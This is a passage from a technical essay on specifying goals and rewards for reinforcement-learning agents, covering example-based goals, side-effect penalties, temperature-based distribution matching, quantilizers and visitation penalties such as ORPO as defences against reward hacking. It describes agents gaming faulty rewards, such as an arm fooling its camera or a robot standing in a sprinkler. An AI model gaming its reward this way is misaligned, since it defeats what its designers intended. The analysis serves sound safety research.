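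VICE can need many examples. Fu and colleagues used 10,000 success states for a task in which an arm pushed an object. Singh and colleagues reduced the number to 80 by adding human feedback during training. At regular intervals, the robot shows a person the highest-scoring state since the last query, and the person says whether it is a success. They chose high-scoring states because false positives do harm there. The table gives success rates over ten trials with a real arm.

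| Task | Classifier trained once | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Draping a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Putting a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

With a fixed set of examples, VICE always draped the cloth, but it was unreliable with the book and never succeeded with the mug. Success rates alone do not show how many failures came from false positives and how many from slow learning. When the robot could also ask questions, a person kept adding to the specification during training by judging states that nobody had thought of at the start. This combined method needed 25 questions for the mug, 50 for the cloth and 75 for the book.

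Even a perfect classifier leaves an ambiguity, which Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021), in *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, describe precisely. The agent needs to know how likely each state s is to count as success. By Bayes' rule,

P(success | s) = P(s | success) × P(success) / P(s)

The examples show how often each state appears among the successes, P(s | success), but not how often people were in that state at all, P(s). If people hand in twice as many examples of one strategy as of another, the first may work better, or they may have tried it more often.

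A common assumption is that the person visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's own data. Eysenbach and colleagues give the example of a person who puts objects away, mostly on a shelf at eye level, while the robot spends more time near the bottom shelf. Suppose both shelves are equally acceptable, but 90% of the examples show the upper shelf and 10% the lower one. If the upper shelf makes up 10% of the robot's own data and the lower one 40%, the ratio of examples to robot data is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the upper shelf and 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 for the lower one. The upper shelf then seems 36 times as good, although it may be much harder for the robot to reach.

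Eysenbach and colleagues also consider the worst case over everything the person might have done. They prove that optimizing for this case is equivalent to minimizing an f-divergence, the squared Hellinger distance, between the agent's state visitation and the distribution of the examples, which is a form of goal matching. The agent should therefore try to reach many of the examples and not only the easiest, which protects it if some are wrong. But an agent that matched the examples perfectly would put 90% of the objects on the upper shelf, copying a habit that was never part of the task.

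Their algorithm, RCE, makes the simpler assumption. It learns to predict future success directly from examples, without a separate reward model. With 200 examples per task, it outperformed earlier example-based methods on all seven simulated manipulation tasks, including hammering a nail. It also learned to reach for objects whose size changed every episode, so the robot could never reproduce an earlier example exactly. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, when states are discrete, RCE performs the same updates as an ordinary algorithm whose reward is proportional to P(success | s), so a wrong assumption about the person becomes a wrong implicit reward.

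### Damage on the way to the goal

A side effect is a change the agent causes that is not part of its task. Suppose a vase stands between the arm and the bin. If the goal includes only the block, the objective does not penalize breaking the vase, so the arm will break it whenever that saves a step.

A goal that specifies the full state requires the vase to be intact, which is an advantage over a short list of requirements that might omit it. However, such a goal also penalizes harmless changes, such as a mug that somebody moved. An exact point goal does not penalize harm that leaves no trace in the final state, such as noise or frightening a passer-by.

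When a designer cannot list everything that matters, one general proposal is to penalize the agent's impact on its environment. Knox and colleagues mention this proposal but warn that it can cause the same problems as shaping. Researchers have proposed several specific versions of the penalty.

A reachability penalty compares the states the agent can still reach with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Pushing the vase aside incurs little penalty because the arm can push it back, but breaking it makes every state with an intact vase permanently unreachable. Suppose those are half of all states, and the penalty is the fraction lost times a weight λ. If the route that breaks the vase gets the block to the bin in 10 steps and the route around it takes 20, the shorter route gains 0.904 − 0.818 = 0.086 in discounted reward at γ = 0.99. The arm avoids breaking the vase only if 0.5λ is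 greater than 0.086, so λ must be greater than about 0.17.

A much larger weight causes a different failure. If putting the block in the bin were irreversible and made half of the reachable states unreachable, then with a weight above about 1.6 the agent would do better by never delivering the block. The designer has to choose λ, decide which states count, and specify what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

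An attainable-utility penalty applies to any action that raises or lowers the agent's ability to perform a set of other tasks, compared with doing nothing. A robot arm that breaks a vase, for example, is penalized because it can no longer do tasks that need one. This method avoids comparing all states, but each of the other tasks needs its own reward function. The designer may be able to generate these functions at random, provided they happen to depend on the things people care about.

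Another approach infers people's preferences from the state of the world before the agent acts. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have taken care to walk round it. To infer this, the agent needs a model of what people could have done, how long they have been there and how competently they act. Dust in a corner might mean that they don't mind dust or that they haven't had time to clean, just as the examples on the upper shelf might reflect preference or habit.

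Each of these repairs can reduce the harm from an incomplete goal, but it also adds something else to specify. A mistake in the weight, the set of other tasks or the model of human behaviour can change which policy is best.

### Are goals easier to get right?

Defenders of goals can accept this and still argue that people make fewer mistakes with examples than with formulas. Singh and colleagues write that users can often judge an outcome more easily than they can program a test for it, and Krakovna and colleagues agree. Eysenbach and colleagues write that a person can supply an example of success without knowing how the robot should achieve it. But when they claim that examples are easier to provide, they are comparing them with full demonstrations, not reward functions.

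An example can also include requirements that the designer never thought of. Krakovna and colleagues say that, to rule out the flipped Lego brick with a formula, the designer must also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the brick to line up with the one below. A recorded state of two stacked bricks already meets both conditions.

A goal example is also easier to check than a weighted sum of reward terms. Anyone can look at a picture of a stacked brick and see whether it shows the intended result. To check a weighted sum, a designer has to work out which behaviour earns the most reward over a whole episode, and experts failed to do this in a grid with only food and water.

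The reply is persuasive when the designer's difficulty is writing the formula. However, checking that an example is a success doesn't check everything else that would count as a match. A picture of a clean floor is a good example of a clean room, but it also matches a room with dirt under the rug. The designer sees the example but not the other states that the map φ or the classifier treats as equivalent.

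To settle whether goals reduce specification errors, researchers would have to ask the same people to specify the same tasks with both goals and rewards, then score the results against what those people wanted. The closest study is *Goals vs. Rewards* by Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), who know of no earlier comparison of this kind. They tested whether people without AI expertise could specify a given behaviour with goals and with rewards, and whether they could predict the behaviour a specification would produce. The researchers expected goals to do better on both. Participants strongly preferred goals, but were about equally accurate with rewards.

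This is evidence against the idea that goals are easier to get right, but it comes from a simple setting. The goals were lists of facts that should be true at the end, every action had a predictable result, and the researchers supplied the target behaviour. The study did not test goal distributions, images or learned classifiers.

Rani and colleagues count a specification as correct if the target behaviour is among the best under it. By that standard, a reward of zero everywhere is correct for any behaviour, because all policies are then equally good. They label such a specification "underspecified", meaning that other behaviours would also be optimal. A comparison of error rates should include these cases, since underspecification is the typical fault of a goal that leaves something out.

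They also give a rule for turning a correct goal into a correct reward, but the rule contains a small error. The agent receives a positive reward for each goal fact that is true when it decides to stop. If the goal has two facts and one is already true, stopping at once earns half the full reward. With γ = 0.99, stopping early is better whenever the other fact would take 69 steps or more, because 0.99^69 is just below one half. Giving the reward only when all the facts are true would fix this error.

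No study seems to have tested goal distributions directly. The 30 experts in Booth and colleagues' study wrote only rewards. An experiment could adapt the design of *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), in which each participant used two methods of designing rewards for grid worlds. Participants in that study always used the same method first, which the researchers acknowledge may have put that method at a slight disadvantage, so a new experiment should vary the order.

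Participants would first rank pairs of recorded behaviours, including some with side effects and some with different risks of failure, to record what they wanted. They would then specify each task as a dense reward, as a sparse reward, and as either a goal distribution or a set of success examples. The sparse reward is needed to separate the benefit of stating a goal from the benefit of leaving out shaping.

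In worlds small enough to solve exactly, the researchers could compute the best policy under each specification and compare it with the participant's rankings, so failures of exploration and learning wouldn't affect the comparison. They should also change the layout after participants have finished, since many of the faulty rewards in Booth and colleagues' study failed only when food and water were far apart. Thirty people would probably be too few, because a failure rate of 53% would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the experiment could miss a moderate difference between goals and rewards.

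## Whether matching a distribution limits the harm of a wrong reward

Even if people make as many mistakes with goals as with rewards, those mistakes might do less harm when the agent matches a distribution, because it optimizes less hard. An agent that maximizes a reward seeks the highest-scoring state, which may score highest only because the reward is wrong there. Matching a distribution instead divides the agent's time among all the states that score well, so a single error should attract only part of that time.

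The argument does not dispense with the reward function, because the goal distribution comes from it:

p_g(s) ∝ exp(r(s)/α)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and the temperature α controls how strongly the distribution favours high rewards. With this goal, minimizing KL(d_π‖p_g) is the same as maximizing the average reward plus α times the entropy of the agent's visits. Any task errors and shaping errors are still in r.

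### How much protection the temperature gives

Suppose 1,000 states have a reward of 0, one state wrongly has a reward of 10, and the agent can divide its time among them in any way. A maximizer spends all its time in the state with the wrong reward. An agent that matches the distribution spends time in each state in proportion to e^(reward/α). With α = 1, the state with the wrong reward has a weight of e^10 ≈ 22,026 and each of the others has a weight of 1, so the agent spends 95.7% of its time in that state. With α = 2, the weight falls to e^5 ≈ 148 and the share to 12.9%.

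If N states have a reward of 0 and the error has size Δ, the share is 1/(1 + N e^(−Δ/α)). It falls below one half when α log N exceeds Δ, which here means α above 1.45. How well this limits the harm therefore depends on the size of the error and the number of other states as well as the temperature. At α = 2, an error of 20 raises the share to 95.7%, and with only ten other states, an error of 10 raises it to 93.7%.

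The assumption of a single wrong state is also favourable. If a robot arm can fool its camera in 1,000 slightly different postures, and each counts as a state with a reward of 10, their combined share at α = 2 is 99.3%.

Raising the temperature also weakens the correct parts of the reward. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 states are good and correctly have a reward of 5, while the other 900 are useless and have a reward of 0. The table shows the shares of time in percent.

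| Agent | Wrong state | Good states | Useless states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Matches, α = 1 | 58.3 | 39.3 | 2.4 |
| Matches, α = 2 | 6.5 | 53.7 | 39.7 |
| Matches, α = 5 | 0.6 | 23.1 | 76.3 |

The share of time in good states peaks at about 62%, near α = 1.5. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar turning point, a "hacking threshold" beyond which favouring the faulty reward more strongly lowers the true reward. A designer would need to know the true reward to find that point exactly. Matching also does worse than maximizing when the reward is correct. Without the faulty state, a maximizer would spend all its time in good states, while the matching agent at α = 2 would spend only 57.5% of its time there.

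The harm may not be small either, since 6.5% is about ten steps in every 150-step episode. If the wrong state is a wreck that the agent cannot leave, the agent could match the target by spending the last ten or so steps of every episode there.

Language and image models offer more evidence, because their developers commonly use a closely related objective. This objective is a learned reward minus α times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. The best solution is the reference distribution multiplied by exp(r/α), so the example above corresponds to a reference that gives all states equal probability. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) explains that this solution moves from plain reward maximization to the unchanged reference model as α increases.

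*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generation, derives a limit on how much matching a distribution can reduce the harm of a wrong reward. If two outputs are equally likely under the reference, the ratio of their probabilities after training is exp(reward gap/α), where α is the temperature. A worse output that wrongly scores higher will therefore be more likely than the better one at every temperature. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a two-outcome example in which the reward looks predictive before training, but training lowers the true rate of acceptable outputs.

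The protection can also weaken over repeated rounds of training. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, the factors exp(r/α) multiply. In the example with 1,000 states of reward 0 and α = 2, the wrong state's share is 12.9% after one round, 95.7% after two and 99.97% after three. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) concludes that repeated updates tend to concentrate on the reward's highest-scoring outputs unless something keeps the model close to its original reference.

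Rescaling the reward makes large errors less harmful but can magnify small ones. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (2026) compares attempts in groups and standardizes the rewards within each group before building the target distribution. If 15 attempts in a group score 0 and a sixteenth wrongly scores higher, that attempt gets about 80% of the target probability at a temperature of 1, whether the error is 10,000 or 0.01.

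### Quantilizers

A different approach uses the reward only to rank the options. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for an agent called a quantilizer. The agent starts from a base distribution over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. A 0.1-quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top 10% of the base distribution.

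A 0.1-quantilizer makes no action more than ten times as likely as it was under the base distribution. If the base distribution has an expected cost of 1, the 0.1-quantilizer therefore has an expected cost of at most 10, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100.

In the world with 100 good states, a 0.1-quantilizer with a uniform base spends 1% of its time in the wrong state and 99% in good ones, and this would be true even if the error were 10 million instead of 10. But the choice of 10% suits this world. A 0.5-quantilizer would spend 79.8% of its time in useless states, and a 0.01-quantilizer would spend 10% in the wrong state.

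*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) sets out when the guarantee holds. True performance is the stated reward plus an unstated part that the designer left out. If the unstated part can only subtract, and the people demonstrating the task lose at most k on average, a q-quantilizer loses at most k/q, and no other strategy has a better guarantee. If the stated reward may instead underestimate performance, and can overestimate it only by a limited amount, either plain imitation or plain maximization has a better guarantee than quantilization.

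Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks. In one, a car earned reward for being far to the right, so a maximizer stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In another, a hopping robot earned reward for leaning forward, so the maximizer leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, the maximizer trapped the ball between two bumpers to collect points. The quantilizers had better true scores than the maximizers on all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the demonstrations only on the hopping task, and the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. Much of their advantage over maximizers may therefore have come from imitating people.

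The guarantee weakens when the agent makes many decisions. If it picks from the top 10% at each of ten steps, it can make a particular sequence of actions 10^10 times as likely as under the base distribution. Carey avoids this by ranking whole policies instead of single actions. MIRI acknowledges the problem and adds that the results depend strongly on the base distribution.

### When a few errors are enormous

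A quantilizer limits the ratio between each new probability and the base probability, while a KL penalty limits only an average of the ratio's logarithm. A 0.1-quantilizer has a KL divergence of log 10 = 2.30 from its base. Another agent with the same divergence could spend 13% of its time in a state that the base visits once in a billion steps, but the quantilizer could visit that state at most once in 100 million steps.

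Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study a reward that is the sum of true utility and an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference policy arbitrarily close to zero. When the true utility is light-tailed, these policies achieve no more of it than the reference policy does.

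The proof works by raising the probability of rewards above some high level t to c/t, which adds roughly c or more to the average reward. If c = 10 and the reward originally exceeds t with probability 1/t³, the KL divergence is 0.15 at t = 1,000 and only 0.0003 at t = 1,000,000. If the original probability were e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 at both values of t.

Heavy tails also make the temperature less protective. The wrong state's share stays below one half only while its error is below α log N. With the 1/t³ tail, the largest error is typically about 10 among 1,000 states and about 100 among a million. At α = 2 the limits are 13.8 and 27.6, so the agent typically spends less than half its time in the wrong state in the smaller world, but almost all its time there in the larger one. With unlimited errors of this kind, the weights exp(r/α) add up to infinity at every temperature,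 so the target distribution does not exist.

The theorem proves that bad policies exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the failure, although bounding the reward can cause other errors. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to avoid a huge loss.

They also prove that if the error and the true utility are independent and light-tailed, and the utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true utility without limit. To see which case applies in practice, they examined two reward models for language models, using up to 30,000 text samples at a time. The rewards looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward text they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02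 in average reward, at a KL divergence of 13.35.

If a reward's errors depend on true quality, the highest-scoring answers can be no better than average even when the errors are light-tailed. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of the average, and is exactly right for all others. The errors are light-tailed and average zero, yet Kwa and colleagues state that the answers with the highest rewards have an average true quality close to zero, because an extreme score is more likely to come from an average answer with a large error than from an extremely good answer.

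*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds a similar divide in a basic model where a measure equals the goal plus an error. If the error is normally distributed, optimizing the measure does little harm. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the highest values of the measure.

When errors in the estimated reward are normally distributed, randomizing the choice puts a limit on the harm they cause. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) compares best-of-n, which generates n answers and picks the one with the highest estimated reward, with a randomized version. As n grows, the average error of the chosen answer grows without bound under best-of-n, but approaches σ_r²/σ under the randomized version, where σ_r is the standard deviation of the errors and σ controls the randomness. Matching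 a distribution at temperature σ gives the same value. With σ_r = 1 and σ = 2, the average error is 0.5, but the chosen answer scores higher than a random one only about 64% of the time.

For heavier tails, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large ratios more strongly. It proves that the average reward is then bounded at a fixed divergence. The proof covers some heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t³.

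### Staying close to a trusted policy's visitation

The χ² divergence also penalizes large ratios strongly. A 0.1-quantilizer has a χ² divergence of 9 from its base, and any agent with that divergence visits the once-in-a-billion state at most about once in 10,000 steps. More generally, an agent cannot change the average of any quantity by more than √χ² times that quantity's standard deviation under the base, so a heavy-tailed error can do only limited harm if its standard deviation is finite.

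Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply this to visitation. They assume that the designer's reward, the proxy, has a correlation of r with the true reward in the states and actions that a trusted base policy visits. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. They prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²))/r

where each gain is the improvement over the base policy in standard deviations, and χ² measures how far the agent's visitation is from the base policy's. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If the agent needs χ² = 4 for the same proxy gain, the bound is −0.25 and no longer guarantees an improvement.

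Their method, ORPO, maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on this divergence. They compared it with the kind of penalty standard for language models, which is based on the difference between the policies' actions. Small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Three of the tests use simulations from Pan and colleagues. In the diabetes simulation, however, the true reward is now the patient's health and the proxy is cost. In the fourth test, a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear watered. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and diabetes values in thousands. Higher is better.

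| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Diabetes | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without a penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| Proxy, KL on visitation | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 |
| Proxy, χ² on visitation | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

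The row for KL on visitation shows a direct test of distribution matching, because that objective is equivalent to matching the base policy's visitation multiplied by exp(proxy/α). It did far better than maximizing the proxy in all four simulations. The χ² penalty did slightly better, and much better in the tomato simulation. In the traffic and diabetes simulations, it closed about 85% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. For a language model, where penalties on actions and on visitation are equivalent, the true reward was 9.16 without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ².

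These figures use the penalty strength that works best under the true reward in each case, but a designer would not know the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, raise this objection and propose maximizing the worst case over all rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy. In the example with r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, their formula guarantees a true gain of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

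They also found that ORPO still visited some states that the base policy never does. The penalty in those states should be infinite, but ORPO estimates the ratio of visitations with a discriminator, which had received too little training. More training greatly reduced these visits. In tests on the same kinds of tasks, the method of Liu, Sun and Zheng had better worst-case returns than ORPO, and its true rewards were competitive. Their method maximizes worst-case return, so this result is weaker evidence than a clear gain in true reward would have been.

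An agent can also keep maximizing reward but rely less on uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards for which several value estimates differ or several simulated annotators disagree, and reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking. This can't correct an error they all share, such as when every annotator judges a floor clean because a patch of dirt is hidden.

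### Why a point goal gets no protection

A goal specified as a single exact state puts all the target probability on that state, just as exp(r/α) puts all the probability on the highest-scoring state as the temperature α falls towards zero. If the designer has named the wrong state, matching this target does as much harm as a sparse reward at that state would.

Smoothing does not restore the protection. If a designer names the wrong state out of 1,001 and gives each of the others a probability of 0.0001, the wrong state still has 90% of the probability. Raising the others to 0.00087 would reduce that to about 13%, but a correctly named state would then get only 13% too. A reward function can indicate which other states are nearly as good, whereas a smoothed point goal treats them all alike. A Gaussian goal favours nearby states, but this helps only if the designer's mistake is small compared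 with the Gaussian's width.

A goal distribution built from many examples is less sensitive to errors in a few of them. If 2 of 200 recorded successes are wrong, an agent that matches all 200 equally will spend about 1% of its time on the wrong ones. A mistake common to all the examples, such as a camera angle that hides the dirt, would still affect the whole distribution.

A designer could combine a point goal with a penalty for diverging from a trusted policy's state-visitation distribution, but the penalty conflicts with exploration. The divergence is infinite for any agent that reaches a goal the trusted policy never reaches. Even if the trusted policy succeeded once in 200,000 episodes, a 0.1-quantilizer that chose among whole episodes would succeed at most once in 20,000. Contrastive RL is most useful on tasks like these, where no available policy reaches the goal.
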